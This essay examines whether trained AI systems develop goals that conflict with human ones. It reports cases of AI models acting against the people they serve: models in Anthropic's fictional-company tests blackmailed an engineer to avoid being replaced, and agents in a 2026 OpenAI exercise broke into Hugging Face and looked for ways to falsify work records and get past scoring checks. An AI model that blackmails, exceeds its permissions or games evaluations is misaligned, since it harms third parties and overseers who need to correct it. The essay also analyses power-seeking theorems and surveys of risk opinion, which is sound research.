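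## Whether trained AI systems acquire aims that conflict with ours

Russell's coffee robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off, but it is one robot with one goal. Alex Turner complained that neither side in the debate with LeCun had asked how common such reasons are. He and four other researchers then proved, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019; final conference version 2021), that in many simple environments the best way to pursue most goals is to keep options open, which usually means staying switched on.

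LeCun and Zador, among others, suspect that people fear machines because they imagine machines have human instincts. Turner and colleagues replied that the machine in their proof has no instincts, so the tendency to seek power comes from the layout of the environment.

### Counting goals

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor. It can switch itself off for good, or it can enter a room and spend the rest of its time either sorting parcels or watering plants. A goal can rank these three outcomes in six ways. Being off comes first in two of the six, so the robot enters the room in the other four. If the room offers n activities instead of two, the robot's favourite outcome is in the room for a share of the rankings equal to

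n / (n + 1).

With nine activities that is 90 percent, and with 99 it is 99 percent.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For an agent in position s, it is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from that position onwards, R(s) is the reward for being there, and E is the average over possible goals. γ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for agents that care more about the distant future. If each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a robot that is off has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A robot that can pick either of two outcomes and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

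"Most goals" here means that if we shuffle any goal's rewards among the outcomes in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting goals will favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. Some goals still favour being off, and a robot with one of those will switch itself off.

The proof covers only agents that always choose the best action for their goal, which no trained system does. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which Turner wrote with Prasad Tadepalli, drops that requirement. Its result holds as long as people can point the same decision procedure at different outcomes by changing its settings, as a driver can enter any address in a satnav. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicts that trained systems will tend to seek power for most choices of reward, to the extent that they optimize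 the reward that developers trained them on.

### What the critics leave standing

The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes such proofs in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that power would be useful to most agents, the second is that most agents would pursue it, and the third is that they would pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. A catastrophe requires the third claim to be true, and he thinks the existing arguments don't establish it.

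Thorstad also objects that resistance to being switched off is the wrong thing to prove. Most burglars would resist arrest, but this doesn't show that most people are burglars. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that their agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

Another of his objections uses the same counting to reach the opposite conclusion. If designers replaced the off state in the corridor with a hundred harmless activities, such as counting sheep in a hundred different ways, the robot's favourite outcome would be one of those activities in 100 of every 102 rankings. Designers could then make nearly all robots safe by telling them about ways to count sheep. Turner could answer that a sensible robot would see that the hundred activities are practically the same. But then the number of outcomes is not enough to predict what the robot will do, and people need to know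 what it cares about.

Thorstad's remaining objection is about how agents get their goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If he adds the options of blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, three-quarters of the ways to shuffle the four values among the four acts make a crime the best choice. The added options don't make him more likely to commit a crime, because his upbringing didn't assign his values by shuffling them, and an AI system's training doesn't either.

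In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the claim with fewer assumptions about the environment. He imagines an agent with a random goal and compares what it could bring about from two positions. If one position allows everything the other does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the extra options extend the range of possible results in every direction, as plenty of money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. The agent would also take risks to reach the better position. If that position is worth 0.9 to the agent, the safe one 0.6 and failure 0, it will gamble as long as the chance of failure is below one in three, since 0.9 × 2/3 is 0.6.

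Real choices seldom fit this pattern, because taking one option usually means giving up another. Tarsney shows that having more options can then make no difference to how likely an agent is to choose a path. In his example, an agent can accept a gamble with a 1/2 chance of outcome A, 1/3 of B and 1/6 of C. Or it can move to a place that offers two other gambles, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 for A, B and C, and one with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Both make B more likely and A less likely than the first gamble does, so they appeal only to an agent that prefers B to A. An agent with random preferences is just as likely to prefer A, so it is no more likely to choose the place with two gambles.

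Tarsney thinks the theory predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome could bring about the one it prefers, whatever that is, so it would give up little by seeking such power. If Tarsney is right, the theory is less useful for predicting the behaviour of the weak systems that people can study safely than of those that could take control.

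Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also starts from random desires but reaches a weaker conclusion. His ideally rational machine tends towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires as they are, and give it more options later. He finds no general tendency towards survival, resources or self-improvement. A machine that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by building up resources first. Gallow also points out that he would find a billion dollars useful but isn't trying to become a billionaire, because it would take time and he would probably fail.

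Gallow and Tarsney disagree about survival because Tarsney assumes that a surviving agent could get the same results as a dead one by doing nothing, which isn't true when survival requires giving something up. Even Gallow's finding about desires is in dispute, since *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. For example, someone who no longer wants to be a doctor isn't irrational to skip medical school.

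Nobody in this exchange has shown that most goals lead to a takeover. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to countries, which often seek power without destroying every rival, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. The arguments support a weaker claim, that by default an agent with arbitrary goals has some reason to keep its options open, and a strong reason to do so if it can get enough power to satisfy almost any goal. None of these proofs describes training, so they don't establish whether developers are producing agents with arbitrary goals.

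### Keys, trees and tumours

Some small AI systems have learned the wrong goal. Thorstad describes one that developers trained to open chests with keys. It learned to pursue the keys themselves, so where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then cut down whole forests where trees were scarce.

Thorstad expects fewer such mistakes from language models, because they learn from text on nearly everything people know. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, a scenario Russell had used as a warning. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

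This shows that the model could recognize an atrocity when someone described one to it. It is weaker evidence of how a system will behave over several days of work with tools, when nobody asks it whether the next step is wrong. More recent evidence is about systems that could take actions.

### Blackmail in an invented company

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published tests of 16 leading models from several developers, including its own. Each model worked as an assistant in a fictional firm. It had a harmless business goal, could read the firm's messages and could send emails without approval. The researchers then told the model that the firm would replace it with a newer one, made the firm's plans conflict with the model's goal, or did both.

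The best-known scenario first appeared in the system card for Claude 4, Anthropic's report on its tests of that model. Willison quotes the description in *Agentic Misalignment*. In the scenario, emails implied that an engineer was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

In the wider tests, leading models used blackmail in 65 to 96 percent of runs when they faced both pressures, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic study*. Some also leaked defence blueprints, and in extreme scenarios some took actions that could have led to a person's death. Models from every developer acted against the firm at least some of the time when that was the only way to protect their position or their goal.

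The obvious objection is that the researchers contrived these scenarios. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* acknowledges that they deliberately left the models no harmless way to achieve their goals, that the models preferred ethical means when they had any, and that Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. The executive's extramarital affair is also suspiciously convenient, since anyone familiar with thrillers would expect it to be used as leverage.

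The percentages therefore measure how models behave in situations like the experiment's, but not how often those situations arise, which only records of real use can show. Suppose one working session in a million puts a model in such a situation, and it then does harm 80 percent of the time, as in the experiment. An office that runs a thousand sessions a year would almost certainly never see a case, while a company that runs a billion would see about 800 a year.

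It also matters whether the models took the scenario seriously. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs where it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 percent of those where it wrote that it was probably in a test. This counts against the idea that the model was knowingly acting out a story. But the researchers could not control what the model believed, so whatever led it to write that the situation was real may also have made blackmail more likely.

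### The attack on Hugging Face

A year later, AI agents did serious harm outside a test they were taking. In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents exercises in breaking into software, intending to isolate them from one another and from other companies' systems. Some of the exercises were impossible because of mistakes that the people who set them had not noticed.

Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied what followed. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Of 533 agents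 that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent soon joined it.

METR judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the required answers, but they believed that OpenAI would also check the record of their work and reject answers they had got by cheating. They spent days looking for ways around this second check, including ways to falsify the record. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in their answers.

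METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
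| Restarting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail. The agents' written reasoning may also not fully reflect why they acted as they did.

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their instructions. One acknowledged this but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the activity malicious and refused to take part. A third held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using its stolen access. One agent suggested to the group that they email a real researcher to ask for data, and another vetoed the idea as manipulation. At most six of the agents in about 1,300 records considered alerting a human, and none did.

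This weakens Thorstad's argument from moral understanding. The agents could say what was wrong with the attack, as GPT-4o could with the tumours, and most joined it anyway. His point about degree still holds, because an agent that will break into a company to pass a test wouldn't necessarily disempower humanity to pass one.

### Four explanations

A will to dominate is the least supported explanation. One agent became a coordinator and sent other agents hundreds of assignments, and recruiters put heavy pressure on some agents to take risks for the group, which looks a little like rank. But the coordinator wrote that it should find ways to delegate and "not own everything", and agents commonly accepted each other's vetoes. The coordinator had hoped that Hugging Face's machines might be connected to the test. When its helpers found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, although its record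 ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of time. An agent that sought control for its own sake would have had a reason to keep what the group had gained.

The evidence fits instrumental goals much better. Two-thirds of the agents in METR's sample were interested in shared equipment or login details, which are useful for many purposes, and agents often tried to get past automated security checks that blocked their next step. They rarely wrote about hiding from people. In Anthropic's tests, too, models that resorted to blackmail did so to keep a job or protect a business goal.

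Self-preservation, usually the first example of an instrumental goal, was surprisingly weak. Agents repeatedly volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own run or ruin their chance of passing. One with plenty of working time left hesitated, then agreed because its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". This is consistent with the calculation behind the coffee robot example, since a robot with nothing left to gain has no reason to guard its switch. That reasoning doesn't explain why agents gave away useful discoveries that did nothing for their own task. Many were copies of the same model and wrote of helping their "peers" or the "collective", so the group's success may have mattered to them as well as their own. Ngo expected this kind of coordination between copies, though it sometimes broke down into conflict.

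Imitation of human text could account for some of the conduct. The models learned from stories in which cornered employees use secrets against their bosses and machines fight back when they are about to be shut down. When one agent discovered the others, it wrote "OH MY GOD!", and several talked about sacrifice. People also commonly excuse their behavior by saying that their "peers" are doing it. Imitation explains the tone of these remarks better than it explains days of technical work towards a higher score. That work more likely comes from the later stage of training, in which developers reward models for completing tasks.

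The plainest explanation is that the agents pursued their task too hard. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote about the incident on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. When the Effective Altruism Forum republished her post, a reader suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to finish, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. The impossible exercises support this explanation, because the agents that looked for a way to cheat were usually those that could not succeed honestly. METR's finding that nearly all the agents in its sample showed interest in the scoring also supports it.

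Over-pursuit and instrumental goals are compatible, since over-pursuit describes what an agent is after and instrumental goals describe how it tries to get it. Together they describe a fault that sounds mild but has large effects. OpenAI wanted the agents to solve the exercises by the intended method, but the agents were after a passing score. Hugging Face was in the way, much as gorillas are when a farmer wants a field. The incident supports Russell on the narrow point that aims can conflict without a will to dominate.

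The attack still fits LeCun's view in some respects. He already considered today's language models unsafe and favours a different design, so their failures don't surprise him. The attack also ended without a struggle for control. Most of the leading agents stopped early on 12 July, probably because something outside the group ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. But by then the agents had been working against OpenAI's instructions for days, a long time for a company to miss a fault it needs to correct.

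### Who checks the developers

Some assessments of the risk are much more reassuring. In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work in ways that contributed to a catastrophe, and rated the risk very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the rating, though not with all of the reasoning. The rating is consistent with the same model's blackmail of fictional engineers in tests, because a model can behave badly when its options are limited and still lack the ability or opportunity to do catastrophic harm. The risk has to be assessed again for each more capable model.

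Outside checks also depend on what the developer allows. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI chose the dates, agreed on the seven questions with the investigators, and could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators spent six days at its offices and could not run the main model involved. The records were too long for them to read themselves, so they relied heavily on another OpenAI model to do it. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. It also admitted that, while drafting its report, it was aware that the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. METR stands by its conclusions and says it disclosed in the report any removal of information important to them.

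One reader of the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* thought these terms were far too restrictive. He wanted neutral investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as American crash investigators, required by law if companies would not agree.

The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to be able to answer this and other questions after such incidents, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause. METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months. If training had rewarded agents for cheating on impossible exercises, OpenAI could correct the exercises and the rewards. If the behaviour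 came from rewarding persistence in general, it would be harder to fix, because persistence is much of what customers pay for.

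## How the argument fares with researchers and the public

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a small 2024 poll of Americans, which is the most direct evidence on how people respond to the second species argument. About 570 people took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to drive humanity extinct or leave it substantially disempowered, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then gave a second estimate. Ten of the arguments came from the list that includes the second species argument. The eleventh, a control, claimed only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

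In the main round, 20 percent of people raised their estimate after reading, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent kept it the same. If the people who changed their estimates had been equally likely to go up or down, a gap this large would have appeared about 7 times in 100. Leaving out the control, the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Estimates were high overall, with an average of 24 percent and a median of 11 percent.

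The second species argument ranked near the middle. People raised their estimates most after reading arguments about familiar human processes getting out of control. In these arguments, AI gives some people the power to impose a future that others would hate, speeds up the invention of other dangerous technologies, or makes events move too fast for anyone to control. Three arguments about dangerous new agents, including the second species argument, ranked next. The argument that experts are worried ranked last.

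The differences between arguments may be mostly due to chance. If 500 people are split among eleven arguments, each argument gets about 45 readers. If every reader had a 20 percent probability of raising the estimate, about nine would do so for a typical argument, but chance could easily produce five for one argument and thirteen for another.

The ratings are even harder to interpret. Every argument averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5, and the control argument, which was about music, had the third-highest rating. People may have meant that it was a good argument about music. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 26 percent to zero.

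Listing counterarguments affected people's estimates more than the choice of argument did. In the first round, each argument had counterarguments printed under it, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. In two later rounds without the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. One reader of the results suggested printing a reply under each counterargument, to test whether people were weighing the objections or just reacting to their presence. The same reader suggested that the argument from expert opinion did poorly because it included experts who put the risk at around 5 percent. Many people's first estimates were higher than that, so they may have moved towards the experts' number.

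People who already follow the subject were not much happier with the list. When AI Impacts posted it on LessWrong, one reader who was worried about AI replied that none of the ten arguments explained that worry very well. Another thought the counterarguments were consistently bad, and also found the claim that people will fail to give AI compatible goals less convincing than it used to be, because language models now understand human motives fairly well.

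Larger polls measure concern about extinction but not what people think of any particular argument that AI could cause it. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59 percent of the public agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing, which 36 percent of that group gave, was that other problems, particularly climate change, mattered more. Someone can hold that view and still accept every step of the second species argument.

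### Machine learning researchers

In early 2022 Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI researchers and asked what they thought of standard arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, later used a language model to pick out the objections in 42 of the interviews. ("P(doom)" is a half-joking name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.) The objections included several that have already come up: that AGI is too far off to worry about, that future AIs will be tools with no goals of their own, and that people can always turn them off.

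In the same year, Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 researchers, picked at random from authors at three leading machine learning conferences, to judge several introductions to AI risk. The researchers rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, agreed with it and found it informative. They preferred a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, followed by a talk by Gates and an article by Sam Bowman. Steinhardt and Bowman are both machine learning researchers. Material by Russell, who named the gorilla problem, came in the next group, and material by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith came last.

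The researchers' comments help explain the order. They wanted to hear from people who work on AI, disliked philosophical approaches and appeals to fear, and asked for empirical evidence instead of speculation. An argument that starts from gorillas seems likely to annoy such readers. But they scored whole readings, so the scores don't show what they thought of any one comparison.

The scores may also measure how controversial a reading was. Steinhardt's series deals with risk only in part of its last instalment, and one reader of the results pointed out that an article on an unrelated topic might have scored highest. Another suspected that the researchers were responding to the writers' reputations, and proposed repeating the study with the names swapped. The results are also old for the field. Researchers who asked for evidence in 2022 could not have read Anthropic's blackmail experiments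 or the reports on the Hugging Face attack, and some might answer differently now.

For his own, more recent survey, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine learning papers, and got 111 replies. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics. Roughly ten were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the results for five of these statements.

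| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers, mean | Academics, mean | Industry, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
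| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Respondents who expected AIs to be tools also tended to think that the risks were overstated and that the off switch would work. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. He says that people with the opposite view, of AI as an uncontrollable agent, compare future AIs to species more than to tools. This comparison is close to the third line of the second species argument, that AI will in effect be a species. However, none of the nine statements mentions species, so the comparison seems to be Field's way of describing the group.

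Most of the experts did not know the arguments well. About 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the term. Scalable oversight refers to ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15 percent of the experts who knew a good deal about it agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research.

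That may be partly true, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about safety, and the safety researchers in the sample need to know these terms for their work. The link is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that belief.

Field also tested whether reading changes experts' minds. He randomly gave each expert one of four texts: an excerpt from Russell on choosing the wrong objective; one from Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*; one from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes very rapid progress in AI; or a magazine article that didn't mention AGI. Readers found Russell's the most plausible. Concern about catastrophe rose slightly after the readings, but the changes were too small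 to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people got past this stage of the survey, or about 22 per text, so it could easily have missed a real but modest effect.

None of these studies tested the gorilla analogy itself on researchers, so the evidence of how machine learning researchers react to it is still anecdotal. Gates's interviews and Field's survey show what researchers think of several of the analogy's steps, and the study with Burns shows what sort of writing they liked in 2022.

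Even researchers' estimates of the danger depend on how the question is worded. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its large surveys of AI researchers reports that apparently unimportant differences in wording change the answers, so the surveys ask about several topics in more than one way. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording. If wording can change that share by 13 points, an analogy presented just before the question might change it too.

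### What people say when they argue about it

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) analysed unprompted views on AI risk from guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview programme with many guests from the technology industry. The September 2026 revision covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. The researchers used language models to extract each guest's conclusions and the chain of premises behind each one, including unstated premises. They then grouped chains with the same causal story.

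The most common pessimistic story about existential risk was misalignment, which appeared in 14 chains from 12 speakers. In this story, very capable AI systems pursue goals that have no place for humans, seek resources and continued operation along the way, and push humanity aside. Another story, in 6 chains from 4 speakers, was about the intelligence gap and went directly from AI surpassing people to AI predicting, exploiting and overpowering them. A further 7 chains, from 6 speakers, described AI making humans obsolete and taking over as a successor species.

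The intelligence-gap story is the closest to the gorilla analogy, and like the analogy, it leaves out the machines' goals. The misalignment story includes them, and it was more than twice as common among these guests. The counts don't show how many guests told both stories, and a speaker who mentioned the gap in intelligence may have been arguing mainly about goals.

On the optimistic side, five speakers claimed, in six chains, that AI has no evolved drives and so no motive to threaten anyone. LeCun and Zador make the same claim. Ten guests denied that there was any credible near-term path to superintelligence. Three argued that the danger would come from a loss of control, not from intelligence, and that people can keep control.

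Truong and colleagues also compared optimistic and pessimistic chains in pairs to find where each disagreement began. About 40 percent began over claims about cause and effect, compared with the 29 percent expected if disagreements arose in proportion to the kinds of premises people used. Another 26 percent began over forecasts, compared with an expected 11 percent. Only 11 percent began over values, which was less than expected.

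One of their examples contrasts LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee control over superintelligence. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether a world with many good AI systems could recover from the failure of a bad one. The history of gorillas helps little with either question. It is more relevant to whether greater intelligence brings power, which is also a question about causes.

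The guests are not typical. Fridman chose them, many are famous, and a different guest list would change the counts. Language models also did most of the reading. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted chains without reservation, which suggests the extraction was reliable, but they did not check how the models later sorted the chains into stories.

### An audience at Harvard and another in Toronto

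On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

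The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The typical answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, and the average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people, 54 of the 89, stayed in the same range. Those who had previously heard less about the subject were more likely to change ranges.

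| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0 | 2 |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject and raised their estimate. Eight of the ten experts did not change their estimates, and the other two lowered theirs. If people who change their estimates are equally likely to go either way, two will both go down a quarter of the time, so the table is weak evidence that the case impresses beginners and fails with experts. A simpler explanation is that the experts had already heard the arguments and taken them into account. All the groups began with similar estimates, so the experts did not start out more sceptical than the others.

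The survey has several other limits. People who choose to spend an evening at a talk about extinction are not typical of the public. Before the talk, 93 percent of them already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll. No comparison group heard a different talk. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, and nobody asked them again a month later. In the experiments on AI persuasion, most of the change in people's views had disappeared within five to ten months. Soares also co-wrote the paper about his own talk. The survey measured the effect of the whole evening, so it does not show what any single analogy contributed.

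The Harvard audience heard many objections and still moved upwards overall, whereas people in the first round of the AI Impacts poll moved downwards after reading counterarguments. The audience also heard Soares reply, unlike the people in the poll, who read no replies. This fits the suggestion that an objection is less persuasive once someone has answered it, but that is only a guess because the two groups differed in many other ways.

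At a Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained votes won. LeCun and Mitchell won by a small margin, though most of the audience still voted with Bengio and Tegmark.

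This result is weaker evidence about what changes people's minds than the Harvard survey. The vote gave only totals, so many people could have switched sides in both directions even if the totals changed little. A side that starts with most of the votes also has more to lose, and debaters can win votes by performing well on stage even when their argument is bad. Like the Harvard talk, the debate covered much more than the second species argument.

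### Why newcomers and specialists might differ

If newcomers do find the gorilla analogy more appealing than specialists do, we can only guess why. The analogy requires no knowledge of computing, and most people have seen gorillas that humans keep in zoos. It also explains how a disaster could happen without a villain, which may surprise people whose idea of dangerous AI comes from films. Newcomers who have not heard the objections about culture and elephants also have no particular reason to doubt the comparison.

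A specialist may notice that the gorilla analogy leaves out training. People who train models spend their days changing the models' behaviour, testing them and discarding the failures, and gorillas never did anything like this to humans. To these people, "AI is like a new species" may sound like a claim from someone who has never trained a model, even when Russell says it. Industry researchers in Field's survey were the group most inclined to see future AIs as tools, which fits this explanation, but there were only about 18 of them.

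Field also draws on Steinhardt's distinction between two ways of thinking about AI risk. Engineers begin with the problems existing systems have and ask which will get worse. Philosophers begin with very advanced systems and are willing to use thought experiments that no current system could act out. The gorilla analogy belongs to the second approach, so an engineer who dislikes it may be objecting to the method while still accepting the conclusion. The 77 percent who wanted technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks might suggest this.

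Specialists may also be tired of the analogy, especially if they have often had to explain that chimpanzees don't control mice. Neither their irritation nor a newcomer's enthusiasm is evidence about whether the argument is right.

### Rewording the argument

Several common objections apply more to the argument's wording than to the worry behind it. Speakers can answer them by making a weaker claim or by stating a step that the short version leaves out.

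| Objection | Wording that invites it | Wording that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans owe their power to culture, not to cleverer brains | "Humans dominate because they are more intelligent" | Humans dominate because they reason, cooperate and build on what others have learned, and AI may become better at all three |
| Elephants don't rule beetles | "The more intelligent species dominates" | A large enough lead in those abilities can bring control over others |
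| Intelligence brings no will to dominate | "AI will want to rule us" | AI may pursue goals that conflict with ours, as a farmer's conflict with a gorilla's |
| AI is a tool, not a species | "AI will be a new species" | Companies are building systems that plan and act over many steps |
| People design AI and can switch it off | "AI will dominate humans" | People could lose control if they fail to find and correct a fault in time |
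| Powerful countries don't wipe out weaker ones | "We will go the way of the gorillas" | People could lose the power to decide their own future, whether or not they survive |
| The argument is speculation | "Think about gorillas" | In July 2026 AI agents broke into a real company's systems while trying to pass a test |

AI Impacts lists the objection about countries among the counterarguments to the second species argument, and adds that most colonized countries eventually gained independence. The rewording answers the point about extinction but not the one about independence. A defender would still have to explain why people could not win back control the way most colonies did. One possible reply is that colonial powers often needed local people's labour and cooperation, while machines might not.

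The other rewordings have drawbacks too. If a speaker says that AI "may become better at all three", a listener can reasonably ask for evidence that it will. The reply to the tool objection does not answer someone who expects companies to keep those systems under close control. In the Hugging Face attack, agents ignored their instructions, but that falls far short of humans losing control of civilization.

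With these changes, the argument might run as follows. Humans get their way over other animals because they reason, cooperate and build on what earlier generations learned. Companies are trying to build AI systems that pursue goals over long periods and could surpass people in all three abilities. If the systems' goals conflict with people's and their makers do not correct them in time, people could lose control of their future even though the systems bear them no ill will.

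This version is harder to refute than the four lines and much closer to Ngo's premises, but it is longer, and a newcomer would probably forget it sooner than the gorilla. A speaker could begin with the gorilla and then give the careful version, so that people remember the image and know what it is meant to illustrate. With specialists, it may be better to leave the gorilla out and begin with an experiment. The complaints that Gates and Burns collected suggest this, but nobody seems to have compared the two approaches.

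Such a comparison would be simple to design. Researchers would read either the gorilla version or the same argument without any animals, chosen at random, and say before and afterwards how likely they thought each step was. Suppose 20 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other raised their estimates. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, by the usual standard of statistical significance, each group would need about

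7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

people. At the response rate Field got, that would mean writing to about 5,700 researchers.
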